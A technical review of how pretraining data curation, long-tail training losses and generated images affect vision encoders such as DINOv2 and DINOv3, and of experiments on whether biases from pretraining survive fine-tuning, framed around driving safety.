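DINOv2, the encoder whose features Meta later used to sort images for DINOv3, was itself trained on a curated dataset. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, started with 1.2 billion crawled web images and a separate group of existing seed datasets, including ImageNet-22k, Google Landmarks and several datasets with fine-grained categories. They removed near-duplicates and copies of benchmark test images from the web images, then used an encoder pretrained on ImageNet-22k to turn every image into features. For each image in a large seed dataset, they retrieved the four web images with the most similar features. For each image in a small seed dataset, they sampled from the cluster of web images that matched it. The final dataset had 142 million images.

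The seeds determine the proportions in the set, so this procedure doesn't balance the data by itself. If no seed shows a wheelchair user in the street, nothing in the procedure selects for such pictures, however many the web pool contains. *Automated data curation for self-supervised learning in underwater acoustic analysis* (2025) makes the related objection that the method still needs a large labelled dataset for matching, although its developers present it as self-supervised.

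Curation at this scale takes a lot of compute, but less than training. Oquab and colleagues used 160 GPUs for under two days to curate their data, or at most 7,680 GPU-hours. They estimate that reproducing the largest DINOv2 model would take 22,016 hours on a newer type of GPU.

### Flattening a long tail with layers of clusters

*Automatic Data Curation for Self-Supervised Learning* (Vo et al., 2024) replaced the seeds with clusters. Ordinary k-means is not enough, because it places many cluster centres where the data is dense. A pool with 9,900 pictures of people on foot and 100 of people in wheelchairs might produce 50 clusters of people on foot and one of wheelchair users. Taking equal numbers from each cluster would still give 50 pictures of people on foot for every picture of a wheelchair user.

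Vo and colleagues therefore run k-means again, this time on the cluster centres. Each centre now counts as one point, however many images its cluster holds. The 50 centres for walkers lie close together and tend to merge, while the isolated centre for wheelchair users is more likely to stay separate. Repeating the step flattens the distribution further. DINOv3 used five levels, with 200 million, 8 million, 800,000, 100,000 and 25,000 clusters.

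The software then samples from the top down, dividing the target number of images among the largest groupings and each share among the clusters inside. Small clusters may not have enough images to fill an equal share. *MarineSet* (2026), which applies the method to underwater recordings, gives the rule as a formula. If N is the target size and sⱼ the size of cluster j, the software finds the cap n that minimises

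|N − Σⱼ min(n, sⱼ)|.

A developer has to choose between a large set and a balanced one. Suppose three clusters hold 9,000, 900 and 100 images. With a target of 300 images, each cluster contributes 100 and the set is balanced. With a target of 1,500, the cap is 700 per cluster, so the clusters contribute 700, 700 and 100, and the smallest makes up 6.7% of the set. With a target of 5,000, its share is only 2%, up from 1% in the original data.

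Chen (2025), in *Revisiting Automatic Data Curation for Vision Foundation Models in Digital Pathology*, found that the smallest top-level clusters of tissue images ran out of images, and that every curated subset with more than 1% of the data was significantly imbalanced. Sampling evenly at one level of the hierarchy also produced nearly the greatest possible imbalance at the other level studied. For DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues kept about 10% of their pool. An equal share of that would have been about 68,000 images per top-level cluster, so any smaller cluster would have run out too.

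A general encoder may also fail to separate images from specialised fields well. *Understanding Ice Crystal Habit Diversity with Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) describes clustering 3.2 million ice crystal images with an encoder pretrained on those same images, so skew in the data could also distort the clusters meant to correct it. The method may also need redesigning for some hospital data. According to *Reference-Guided Data Curation for 3D Medical Vision-Language Pretraining* (2026), the version for pathology, which works on small patches of a slide, does not carry over directly to radiology, where each scan is a connected three-dimensional volume.

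### Results with curated and raw data

Oquab and colleagues compared their curated images with 142 million drawn at random from the same web pool. They trained the same network on each set for the same number of steps, so only the choice of images differed. On iNaturalist 2018, which they had not used for curation, accuracy rose from 68.0% with random images to 82.3% with curated ones. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to be difficult, it rose from 59.4% to 73.9%.

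The benefit was much smaller for whole scenes. Accuracy at recognising types of places rose only from 67.2% to 67.6%. On ADE20K, which involves labelling every pixel of a scene, pretraining on the random images scored slightly higher, at 48.5 against 47.7. The difference may be noise, but labelling the parts of a scene is closer to what a car's perception system does than naming a species is.

Siméoni and colleagues ran a similar test for DINOv3, with a shortened training schedule. The scores below are all out of 100.

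| Pretraining data | ImageNet, linear probe | ObjectNet (difficult photographs) | iNaturalist 2021 (species) | Paris (landmark retrieval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pool | 84.8 | 70.3 | 70.1 | 63.3 |
| Clustering only | 85.4 | 72.3 | 81.3 | 85.2 |
| Seed retrieval only | 86.7 | 70.7 | 86.0 | 82.7 |
| Full mixture | 87.2 | 72.8 | 87.0 | 85.9 |

Clustering alone raised the landmark score by 21.9 points but the ImageNet score by only 0.6. A developer who looked only at ImageNet would have concluded that image selection barely mattered. These experiments are good evidence that the choice of pretraining images can cause large differences in what an encoder represents. They don't show whether curation helps the people and conditions that matter for safety, because neither team broke the results down by group or tested night scenes.

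### The case for uncurated data

Goyal, Duval and colleagues (2022), in *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images*, argued against curating the pretraining data. They trained SEER, a 10-billion-parameter network, on a billion random public Instagram images. A sample of 10 million of these images came from 192 countries. They report that the model was more robust, fairer and less likely to assign harmful labels than supervised models or models trained on ImageNet.

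SEER differed from the models it was compared with in size and amount of data as well as in the lack of curation, so these advantages cannot be attributed to uncurated images. Size evidently mattered, because Goyal and colleagues found some of these properties far less developed in smaller models trained on the same data. They suggest that a network with too few parameters may learn only the predominant concepts. This is a concern for vehicles, whose onboard computers usually run much smaller networks. The random sample was also limited to images that Instagram users chose to post publicly, and it excluded images from the European Union for legal reasons.

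Oquab et al. and Siméoni et al. later compared their models trained on curated data with SEER on Dollar Street, a collection of 16,073 household photographs from 289 homes in 54 countries. A classifier has to recognise 94 kinds of things in the photographs.

| Encoder | Low income | High income | Gap | Africa | Europe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEER (uncurated) | 59.7% | 86.6% | 26.9 | 65.9% | 85.6% | 19.7 |
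| DINOv2 (curated) | 67.4% | 90.5% | 23.1 | 74.0% | 89.7% | 15.7 |
| DINOv3 (curated) | 69.6% | 90.9% | 21.3 | 76.7% | 90.7% | 14.0 |

(The text of the DINOv2 paper gives gaps of 31.7% for income and 25.7% for region, which do not match the accuracies in its own table.)

The curated encoders were more accurate for every group and had smaller gaps, which is evidence against any general claim that curation makes features less fair. But the three encoders also differ in architecture and training method, so the table doesn't show that curation reduced the gaps. A Dollar Street comparison of DINOv2 or DINOv3 models trained on raw and curated data would have been more informative. DINOv3 still had a large gap, with errors on 30.4% of images from low-income homes and 9.1% of images from high-income homes.

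Dollar Street measures these gaps fairly poorly. *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (2022) notes that it has few households, with about 56 images of each on average, so a handful of unusual homes can affect a group's score. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) classes 55% of Dollar Street's African images as low-income and none of its European ones, so part of the gap between the continents reflects income differences. The size of the gap also depends on the test set. *DataComp* (2023), a study of datasets for models trained on images and captions, found a smaller disadvantage for the worst-off group on GeoDE, another geographically varied collection, than on Dollar Street.

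Oquab and colleagues also examined how a classifier on DINOv2's frozen features labelled 2,955 images of people. It assigned a human label to 97.3% of darker-skinned women, 97.7% of lighter-skinned women, 86.1% of darker-skinned men and 84.0% of lighter-skinned men. Among age groups, people over 70 had the lowest rate, at 88.7%, while SEER's rate for the same group was 82.3%. Labels related to crime appeared in two cases, both with prison-like bars in the background. Oquab and colleagues saw no clear pattern of bias but warned that a more thorough evaluation might find flaws. How a classifier labels a picture of a person is also poor evidence of whether a detector would miss that person at the edge of a dark road.

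### Changing the loss

A developer can also keep the images and change how training uses them. Tian, Hénaff and van den Oord (2021) made an early proposal of this kind in *Divide and Contrast*. They found that contrastive training on less-curated images produced much worse features, and suggested that a varied, long-tailed pool gives the encoder less relevant images to compare. Their method alternates contrastive training with clustering, which supplies comparison images that are harder to tell apart. A rare frame would then stand out less from the rest of its batch.

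Liu and colleagues had found that encoders overfit rare images, so they regularised those images more strongly. Their method builds on sharpness-aware minimisation. At each step, it shifts the encoder's weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. This favours solutions whose loss stays low when the weights change a little, which tend to generalise better to new images. To target rare images without using labels, the method estimates how densely other images surround each one in feature space and gives isolated images more influence over the shift. Liu and colleagues report that this closed the small gap they had found between balanced and skewed sets of the same size. The method needs a second gradient calculation at every step, which roughly doubles the computation.

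Temperature schedules add almost no computation to training. In the contrastive loss given earlier, each comparison view pushes on an image in proportion to exp(sim/τ), where the temperature τ is normally constant. If two comparison views have similarities of 0.9 and 0.1, the more similar one has about 2,981 times as much weight as the other at τ = 0.1, but only 2.2 times as much at τ = 1. A low temperature therefore makes the encoder separate near neighbours, while a high one leaves groups of similar images closer together. Kukleva, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Temperature Schedules for Self-Supervised Contrastive Methods on Long-Tail Data*, argue that common classes benefit from grouping and rare ones from separation, so they raise and lower τ during training to get some of both.

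Jiang and colleagues' self-damaging contrastive learning (SDCLR) uses a second copy of the encoder with its smallest weights set to zero. Such pruning tends to first erase what a network has learned about rare examples. The loss is lower when the full and pruned copies produce similar outputs for two views of the same image. Their outputs differ more for rare images, so those images contribute more to training. SDCLR renews the pruned copy as the encoder changes and requires no labels or class counts.

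All of these methods can only change how much weight training gives to images already in the dataset, so they cannot emphasise wheelchair users after dark if the dataset has no images of them.

### Adding generated images

Laitenberger, Kataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Representations by Identifying and Generating Under-Represented Data*, tried to fill sparse regions with new images. Their method, BRIDGE, works in cycles:

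1. The software trains the encoder for 100 passes through the data, which initially consists of about 10,000 images.
2. It computes each image's features zᵢ, scales them to length 1, and scores the image by its mean squared distance to its 100 nearest neighbours: dᵢ = (1/100) Σ ‖zᵢ − z‖². A high score means that the image has few close neighbours.
3. It sets aside the 75% of images with the lowest scores and the 1% with the highest. From the band that remains, it takes 2,000 candidates and picks 500 that lie far apart in feature space.
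4. An image generator, Stable Diffusion 3, makes five variants of each, which keep the coarse structure and change texture, pose or colour.
5. The software adds these 2,500 images to the set and training continues.

Four rounds of generation double the set to about 20,000 images. Laitenberger and colleagues pretrained encoders on five sources and tested each on seven classification tasks (cars, aircraft, flowers, pets and three general datasets). They compared the method with ordinary SimCLR, a temperature schedule and SDCLR. The table gives the average linear-probe accuracy over the seven tasks.

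| Pretraining source | SimCLR | Temperature schedule | SDCLR | BRIDGE | BRIDGE minus SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100, long-tailed | 39.8% | 39.6% | 15.1% | 42.5% | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-10, long-tailed | 29.1% | 26.2% | 13.8% | 34.2% | 5.1 |
| CIFAR-100, long-tailed | 23.8% | 21.9% | 13.2% | 34.4% | 10.6 |
| PASS, 10,000 photographs | 36.8% | 37.3% | 14.8% | 39.9% | 3.1 |
| DiffusionDB, 10,000 AI-generated images | 37.7% | 37.8% | 15.2% | 40.1% | 2.4 |

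SDCLR's very low scores are probably an artefact of the set-up, as Laitenberger and colleagues note that its pruning schedule was designed for larger datasets. The temperature schedule had a strength that is not visible in the averages. After pretraining on long-tailed ImageNet-100, it scored 56.7% on recognising those same classes, ahead of BRIDGE at 53.8% and SimCLR at 50.4%. It did worse elsewhere, for example on aircraft, where it scored 15.0% against SimCLR's 19.6%.

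BRIDGE's encoders also received about 1.5 times as many gradient updates as the others in the table, because its dataset grew while the number of passes stayed the same. In a separate experiment that used a small vision transformer and equal numbers of updates, average accuracy still rose by 2.0 points with SimCLR, 2.8 with MoCo v3 and 2.2 with DINO. With a masked autoencoder it rose by 0.8, which is within the variation between repeated runs. Extra training therefore does not account for the whole benefit, but a gain of two to three points is better supported than a gain of ten.

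### Balancing classes against adding images

In the BRIDGE paper, Laitenberger and colleagues examined class balance by cutting two sets of the same expected size from ImageNet-100. In the skewed set, the target number of images per class ranged from 1,280 down to 5. In the other, they thinned every class equally. SimCLR averaged 31.1% and 31.2% on the two sets. With BRIDGE, the skewed set yielded 42.3%, an improvement of 11.1 points.

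The apparent findings that balancing the classes barely helps and that generating images helps a lot are both uncertain. In the main comparison, SimCLR averaged 39.8% on long-tailed ImageNet-100, not 31%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. BRIDGE improves on that higher baseline by only 2.7 points. The small effect of balancing is consistent with the small losses from skew that Liu and colleagues found, but like theirs, it is an average over whole tasks and may hide losses on rare classes. It also varied by more than a point between repeated runs.

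It is also unclear why the added images help. When Laitenberger and colleagues lowered the bottom of the band from the 75th percentile to the 1st, the average barely changed, from 42.3% to 42.1%. The candidates in that version are images with the most common level of sparsity, so the method worked about as well without targeting sparse regions. Picking images at random gave 35.5%, perhaps because random selection neither spreads the choices apart nor removes the extremes. The generator also made a large difference, as switching to FLUX, run with only six sampling steps, lowered the average to 35.0%. Restoring real images that the researchers had withheld gave 40.7%, close to the 41.5% for generated images in the same comparison.

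### Hazards outside the selected band

BRIDGE leaves out the most isolated images because many are corrupt files or odd crops that a generator cannot vary faithfully. Laitenberger and colleagues justify this with a model. Let b(d) be the benefit of a faithful variant of an image with score d, ρ(d) the probability that the generator produces one, and λ the cost of an unfaithful one. The expected value of generating a variant is

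u(d) = ρ(d) b(d) − (1 − ρ(d)) λ.

Benefit rises with isolation while fidelity falls, so the best isolation score is an intermediate one. If benefit is b(d) = b₀dᵝ, fidelity is ρ(d) = ρ₀e^(−μd) and λ = 0, the best score is d = β/μ. Laitenberger and colleagues used fixed percentiles and did not estimate β or μ. In their model, benefit means lower average error on later tasks. A safety engineer who considers a rare hazard much more important than a common scene would choose a larger β, which moves the best score towards the images that BRIDGE excludes.

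The runs also excluded more images than the 1% in the method's definition. In every run, the 2,000 candidates were those just above the 75th percentile. In the first round, with 10,000 images, the candidates reached only to about the 95th percentile, so the most isolated 5% received no variants. In the fourth round, with 17,500 images, the most isolated 14% or so received none.

If 10 of the 10,000 images show wheelchair users, at least 91 of the 100 nearest neighbours of each must show something else. The method generates variants of these images only if their scores lie between the dense 75% and the excluded tail. If the encoder represents wheelchairs distinctly, the images will be far from their neighbours and may fall in the tail. They may instead fall in the dense 75% if it represents wheelchair users much like people on foot, because their scores will then be low. Generating from the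 tail would not be a simple remedy, because choosing the 500 most isolated images gave an average of 34.3%, the lowest of the selection rules. Someone would have to separate the hazards from the damaged files by hand, which is feasible for 500 images but laborious for the most isolated 1% of a billion.

Even when the software selects the right image, the generator may alter the part that matters. Given an image of a wheelchair user at night, it could turn the chair into a bicycle or brighten the road, and without labels nothing would record the change. Laitenberger and colleagues did not measure fidelity directly, and they acknowledge that the generator introduces biases from its own training data. The errors may also accumulate, because the generator was increasingly producing variants of its own output. Generated images made up 7–13% of the selected images in an early cycle and 34–45% in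 a late one.

Filters can remove images of hazards before clustering begins. Siméoni and colleagues drew on Instagram images that had already passed the platform's content moderation. A rule against graphic pictures could exclude photographs of people lying in the road after a crash, and clustering cannot restore images missing from the pool.

BRIDGE lengthened training by about 30–45% on small datasets, and Laitenberger and colleagues did not test it on large ones. The 10,000 images it adds would be 1% of a million-image dataset and less than 0.001% of DINOv3's dataset.

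## Experiments on whether bias survives fine-tuning

Many teams download a pretrained encoder instead of training their own. They then control only the fine-tuning data, so they need to know whether sound fine-tuning data will correct a flaw the encoder already has. *From Global to Local* (2025), a study of CLIP, uses the term "bias transfer" for when biases in a pretrained model cause biases in the model adapted from it.

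### A weight that fine-tuning never changes

Suppose a classifier uses two features to decide whether an image shows a pedestrian. The first, x₁, is 1 if the image contains a person-shaped outline and −1 if not. The second, x₂, is spurious and measures how strongly the stripes of a crossing stand out. The classifier reports a pedestrian when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above zero, and pretraining has set both weights to 1.

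Fine-tuning adjusts the weights by gradient descent. For an image x with label y (1 for a pedestrian, 0 for none), the gradient of the usual logistic loss is

(σ(w·x) − y) x,

where σ turns the score into a probability. If the engineers fine-tune only on roads without crossings, x₂ is always zero, and so is the second part of every gradient. Training might raise the first weight to 3, but the second stays at 1. When the car later approaches an empty crossing with bold stripes, x = (−1, 4), the score is −3 + 4 = 1, and the classifier reports a pedestrian who is not there.

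Removing the misleading cue from the fine-tuning data therefore leaves the fault in place, but adding a counterexample reduces it. For an empty crossing, with x = (−1, 1) and y = 0, the score is 0 and the gradient is (−0.5, 0.5), so one step of size 1 changes the weights from (1, 1) to (1.5, 0.5). If the fine-tuning images instead show pedestrians on crossings, with x = (1, 1) and y = 1, a step of the same size raises both weights to 1.12 and strengthens the fault.

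Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, give a general argument for why bias can survive fine-tuning. Each gradient is a multiple of a training image, so fine-tuning can only change the weights along combinations of those images. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a few thousand images cannot cover every direction, and the pretrained weights stay unchanged in the directions they miss.

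The argument is exact only for a linear model trained with plain gradient descent. Weight decay, a common addition that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, would gradually shrink the unused weight too. In a deep network, the same weights process many kinds of input, so training on one kind can change the response to another. Salman and colleagues therefore tested the idea on real networks.

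### Planted cues and biased photographs

Salman and colleagues used labels to pretrain all their networks. In their first experiment, they pasted a yellow square onto some of ImageNet's dog pictures, for example 10% of them, and left the labels unchanged. They pretrained a ResNet-18, a small image network, on this data and adapted it to other classification tasks whose images had no squares. They then added the square to test images that the adapted network had classified correctly, and counted how often it now misclassified them. They compared the results with those of a network pretrained on unaltered ImageNet.

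The method comes from research on data poisoning. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg had planted a trigger in a dataset of stop signs and found that detectors still responded to it after fine-tuning.

The other experiments used cues that occur naturally in photographs:

- **Dogs with people.** The pretraining images showed dogs, but not cats, together with people. The fine-tuning set had 485 cats and 485 dogs and no people at all.
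- **Age and gender.** The pretraining task was to classify faces as young or old, using 4,000 young women, 1,000 young men, 1,000 old women and 4,000 old men. The most balanced fine-tuning set had 2,500 faces from each of these four groups.
- **Biases already in ImageNet.** An ordinary ImageNet network associates a chain-like pattern with the class "chainlink fence" and a yellow circle with "tennis ball". The team adapted such a network to CIFAR-10, which has neither class, and overlaid the patterns on the test images.

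The table shows whether the adapted network was still sensitive to the cue.

| Cue | Fine-tuning data | Frozen encoder | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square | No squares | Yes | Yes, but less |
| Yellow square | Squares spread evenly over all classes | Yes, in part | No |
| People beside dogs | No people | Yes | Yes |
| Gender as a sign of age | Balanced by age and gender | Yes | Yes |
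| Chain pattern, yellow circle | Neither class present | Yes | Yes |

Fine-tuning on the debiased target set removed the model's reliance on the planted square only when all the layers could change. With a frozen encoder, the new classifier has to use features that already mix the square with useful information, and counterexamples can only change how it relies on those features.

Balanced data did not remove the link between gender and age, even under full fine-tuning. The paper's main text describes the data for one face result as having equal numbers of men and women, while the appendix lists that set as 80% women. However, the bias also persisted with the fully balanced set reported in the appendix. This link may be harder to undo because apparent age and gender both depend on skin, hair and the shape of the face, whereas a yellow square is easy to separate from a dog.

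Adding the square to more pretraining images made the pretrained network more sensitive to it, but sensitivity after transfer showed no clear trend. Altering a small number of images was enough for the sensitivity to remain after transfer, which makes it hard to judge the risk by counting how often a cue appears.

The result for full fine-tuning also depends on the network. Salman and colleagues repeated the yellow-square test with other standard architectures, and the bias transferred to all of them when the encoder was frozen. After full fine-tuning, though, the bias was weaker in all of them than in ResNet-18. The ResNet-18 results may therefore overstate how much of a planted cue survives full fine-tuning in general.

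### How much fine-tuning data it takes

In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) reached a more hopeful conclusion. They used a larger network, ResNet-50, and always trained all of its layers. As a severe case of bias, they pretrained one network to classify faces as men or women, which ensured that its features encoded gender. As controls, they pretrained three others to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces. All of this pretraining was supervised.

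They then fine-tuned each network on 1,024 faces to recognise one of 11 attributes. They measured bias as the difference between women and men in the false positive rate, the share of faces without the attribute that the network wrongly marks as having it. The network pretrained on gender was no more biased than the most biased control for seven of the attributes, but it was more biased for the other four (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes).

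Bias transferred more when the attribute was strongly associated with gender in the fine-tuning data and when it was harder to see than gender, which helps to explain the split. In both cases gender is an easy substitute for direct evidence of the attribute. The analysis had only 22 observations and wide margins of error, although both effects were significant at the 5% level.

The inherited bias weakened as the researchers increased the fine-tuning set from 16 images to the full dataset of about 130,000. For earrings, the networks pretrained on gender and those pretrained on a control attribute became equally biased at around 512 images. For bags under the eyes, this took around 4,096. Networks trained from random weights were less biased but much less accurate when labels were scarce.

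### Changing the fine-tuning mix

Wang and Russakovsky also tested self-supervised encoders, using published versions of MoCo and SimCLR, along with two supervised encoders and a network with random weights. One test used a set with equal numbers of men and women, but women made up only 20% of the faces with bags under the eyes. Of the five starting points, MoCo gave the most accurate result and the most biased one.

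The team then raised the share of women among the faces with eye bags, either by bringing in different images or giving more weight to existing ones. The table shows the results for MoCo. AUC is the chance that the network scores a face with the attribute higher than a face without it. A negative gap means more false positives for men.

| Women among faces with eye bags | AUC, new images | Gap, new images | AUC, reweighted | Gap, reweighted |
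|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.892 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.886 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

Moving from 20% to 30% cut the gap by about two fifths with no visible loss of accuracy. Reweighting helped less but required no new photographs.

The same approach worked on COCO's more varied scenes, though less regularly. For recognising chairs, MoCo reached an AUC of 0.81 with a gap of −0.015, and an encoder pretrained on labelled photographs of places reached 0.84 with a gap of −0.024. Raising the share of women in the chair pictures from 20% to 40% left the second encoder's AUC at 0.84 and reduced its gap to −0.002. For every object and attribute tested, some mix preserved the accuracy of a more biased model while lowering its bias.

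These results are encouraging for anyone who has downloaded a self-supervised encoder, but they do not show where the bias came from. Wang and Russakovsky did not change the data that MoCo or SimCLR was pretrained on, and the fine-tuning set was initially skewed, so MoCo's gap of 0.46 reflects both the pretraining and the fine-tuning data.

One experiment on under-representation used supervised pretraining. A label such as "light hair" covered two types, blond and brown, but the encoder had learned to recognise only one of them. After fine-tuning on 128 images with equal numbers of both types, its AUC on the other type was 0.124 lower than that of an encoder pretrained on that type. With 1,024 images, the gap shrank to 0.036 but remained statistically significant.

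Raising the neglected type's share of the positive examples in fine-tuning from 10% to 30% made up for the gap in pretraining in six of 12 pairs with 128 images, and in eight of 12 with 1,024. It fell short in the others, so a team with few pictures of wheelchair users may need to add more than a modest number.

A last test used 15 kinds of household object from Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from homes in many countries. With 128 fine-tuning images, 90% from COCO and 10% from Dollar Street, accuracy was 8.4% after pretraining on ImageNet and 13.1% after pretraining on the more geographically varied GeoDE. When Dollar Street supplied 20% of the images, the ImageNet encoder reached 21.7%. Replacing about 13 COCO images with Dollar Street images therefore raised accuracy more than changing the pretraining set did. All of these accuracies are very low, though. An answer counts as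 correct if the right label is among the network's top five, and five random guesses from 15 labels would succeed a third of the time. The classifier may have chosen from a longer list of labels, which would make chance accuracy lower, but a comparison between such weak classifiers is still poor evidence about a working system.

### Why the two studies disagree

Wang and Russakovsky attribute the difference to frozen layers, because Salman and colleagues kept the encoder fixed in many of their experiments. This fits the yellow-square result, where fine-tuning every layer on balanced data removed the square's effect. It doesn't fit the face result, where the network was still more sensitive to gender than one with unbiased pretraining after Salman and colleagues fine-tuned every layer on 10,000 balanced images. That is more than twice the number at which the gap for eye bags closed.

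The pretraining tasks may explain some of this difference. Salman and colleagues' network learned to judge age from a dataset in which gender was a useful clue, and its new task was again to judge age, so it could keep most of its old solution. Wang and Russakovsky's network learned to recognize gender and then had to learn to recognize something else, such as earrings. The two teams measured bias differently, too. Wang and Russakovsky also searched for the best learning rate and weight decay for fine-tuning, and these settings can affect how far a network moves from its starting point.

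The content of the fine-tuning data matters as well as the amount. The cat and dog images contained no people, so fine-tuning on them could not teach the network to ignore people. Similarly, fine-tuning on roads without crossings could not correct the weight a network gives to stripes. The face datasets in both studies included women and men, except for one all-female set that Salman and colleagues used.

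A bias can sometimes be corrected even when the encoder is frozen. Wang and Russakovsky cite Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, who overcame spurious correlations by retraining only the last layer, with access to all 130,216 training faces in CelebA. Few safety-critical tasks have that many labelled examples of the group at risk. The evidence gives less reason to expect later training to remove a bias from planners that keep DINOv3 frozen, such as the one described earlier, than from networks whose layers are all fine-tuned.

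Fine-tuning on more data can strengthen a bias from pretraining if the new data shares it. Wang and Russakovsky built a version of COCO in which the objects in a picture strongly predicted the gender of the person. Increasing the fine-tuning set from 1,000 to 10,000 images widened the gap between a network pretrained on gender and a control. They suggest the network continued to benefit from the cue because the set was so skewed.

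Hospital images may have the same problem. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, studied a transformer pretrained with labels on ImageNet-21k. In 123 of 200 chest X-rays, one component of the network directed far more attention to the top left corner, where scanners stamp text, than to the lungs. After full fine-tuning on X-rays, it still did so in 121 of the 123. They attribute this to the training loss, which never penalises attention to the stamp because the stamp correlates with the hospital, and the hospital with how common a disease is.

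Muhumuza and Kalenzi's tests do not establish whether the network's persistent attention to text affects its diagnoses. Switching off this component and two similar ones changed 9.8% of predictions for the affected images and 11.7% for the others. They conclude that other components carry the same information, but the network may instead make little use of the text.

### Tests on self-supervised encoders

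There is less evidence about encoders trained without labels. Park, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Debiasing Using Low Rank Regularization*, pretrained three kinds of these encoders on skewed face datasets, froze them, and trained a linear classifier on each. The table gives accuracy on the test faces for which relying on the misleading cue would give the wrong answer.

| Target and misleading cue | Supervised network | SimCLR | VICReg | SimSiam | SimCLR with counterexamples weighted up |
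|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender; cue is age | 45.4% | 36.4% | 32.3% | 28.2% | 59.5% |
| Race; cue is gender | 65.7% | 56.3% | 51.0% | 48.5% | 63.7% |
| Heavy make-up; cue is gender | 54.2% | 46.9% | 48.6% | 39.9% | 58.4% |

Each task has two possible answers, so several of these scores are worse than guessing. The self-supervised encoders did worse than the supervised network, but only the supervised network had all its layers trained on the labels. When Park and colleagues instead fine-tuned all of SimCLR's layers on a tenth of the make-up labels, its accuracy was 50.5%, against 51.5% for a supervised network trained on the same labels. The difference is well within the variation between runs.

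The last column is the most informative about the source of the errors. To find counterexamples, the team trained a second SimCLR encoder with an extra penalty that pushed its features to duplicate one another. This encoder loses fine detail and relies heavily on the misleading cue, so if a linear classifier using its features gets a training image wrong, that image is likely a counterexample. In the first task, this method found 76% of the counterexamples, compared with 45% when the team used the ordinary encoder's errors.

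Park and colleagues then gave those images more weight when they trained a new linear classifier on the ordinary encoder. In the first task, accuracy rose from 36.4% to 59.5%, although the encoder had not changed. Its features therefore already contained the information needed for the higher accuracy, and at least that part of the failure came from the labelled data and how the classifier used it. The gains may be somewhat overstated, since the team chose which models to report partly by their accuracy on the test images.

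Two features of the design limit what the experiment can show about pretraining. The encoders and classifiers learned from the same skewed datasets, with no encoder pretrained on balanced faces for comparison. The team also left out three datasets, with coloured digits, corrupted photographs and birds on misleading backgrounds, because SimCLR already ignored their misleading cues. The table therefore shows cases where self-supervised features go with a bias and omits three where they did not.

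Results for newer encoders vary as much with the test as with the encoder. *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* (2025) compares classifiers trained on one image per class, using datasets where the background is a misleading cue that changes in the test set. When those images were random training photographs, DINOv2 scored 68.1% on Spawrious and CLIP scored 46.2%. On Waterbirds, which shows land and water birds, DINOv2 scored 57.1% and CLIP scored 71.9%. Scores varied by several points between runs, and no encoder was the safest on both datasets.

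Simple processing of frozen features can also help. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports that rescaling DINO features to be uncorrelated and vary equally raised accuracy on the worst-performing group. On faces, scaling each feature separately worked about as well.

One recent experiment did plant a cue in the pretraining data, though not for a self-supervised encoder. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) recompressed ImageNet pictures with 22 different JPEG settings and assigned one setting to each class. They varied the probability that a picture received its class's setting instead of a random one. The stronger the link, the more a supervised network's features encoded information about compression, and the more compression interfered with recognising objects. Training on image-caption pairs gave a similar result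 for camera settings. A vehicle maker that changes its camera supplier could have this problem even if the new images look the same to a person.

The same work suggests that some self-supervised encoders may be less affected more because of the image alterations used in their training than because of the absence of labels. Earlier tests had ranked DINOv2 among the least sensitive large encoders. When Stojnić and colleagues applied DINOv2's training alterations (colour changes, blurring and conversion to grey) to a supervised network, its sensitivity fell sharply. All these measurements used frozen features, so they do not show what fine-tuning would change.

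None of these experiments added a misleading cue to unlabelled pretraining data, held everything else constant and measured the cue's effect after full fine-tuning. The test with PASS, the pretraining set without people, comes closest, but it examined a gap in coverage rather than a misleading cue.

### When fine-tuning erases rare cases

Fine-tuning can also remove useful knowledge. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models, which take images and answer in text, before and after fine-tuning for driving. Pretraining on broad collections of images and captions had taught these models about objects that seldom appear in driving data, such as animals or debris, and the paper measured how much of this knowledge remained.

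They first searched about 200,000 driving scenes for rare ones. Each element of a scene, such as a police officer or a goose, received a rarity score of

r(e) = log[(N + α) / (nₑ + α)],

where N is the number of images, nₑ the number that contain the element, and α a small constant. With natural logarithms and a negligible α, an element in half the images scores 0.7, and one in 20 of 200,000 images scores 9.2. The software added up the scores in each scene and adjusted for the number of objects. Annotators then checked about 2,500 of the highest-scoring scenes and kept 1,000.

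A language model scored each answer on whether it mentioned the important objects clearly (1 point), vaguely (0.5) or not at all (0). The recall score is the average of these points, and the retention rate is the recall score after fine-tuning divided by the score before. The driving model RecogDrive-8B had a recall score of 41.3, compared with 55.2 for its base model, InternVL3-8B. But its score on traffic questions rose from 42.4 to 45.5, so testing only those questions would have shown an improvement. In one example, RecogDrive overlooked kerbs and rocks that the base model had recognised.

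Mao and colleagues also fine-tuned one base model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, in several ways on their own varied set of driving scenes.

| Version | Recall of important objects | Retention | Traffic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 36.8 | – | 28.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 23.6 | 64.3% | 35.4 |
| LoRA | 23.8 | 64.6% | 22.3 |
| Drive Expert Adapter | 29.0 | 79.0% | 41.0 |

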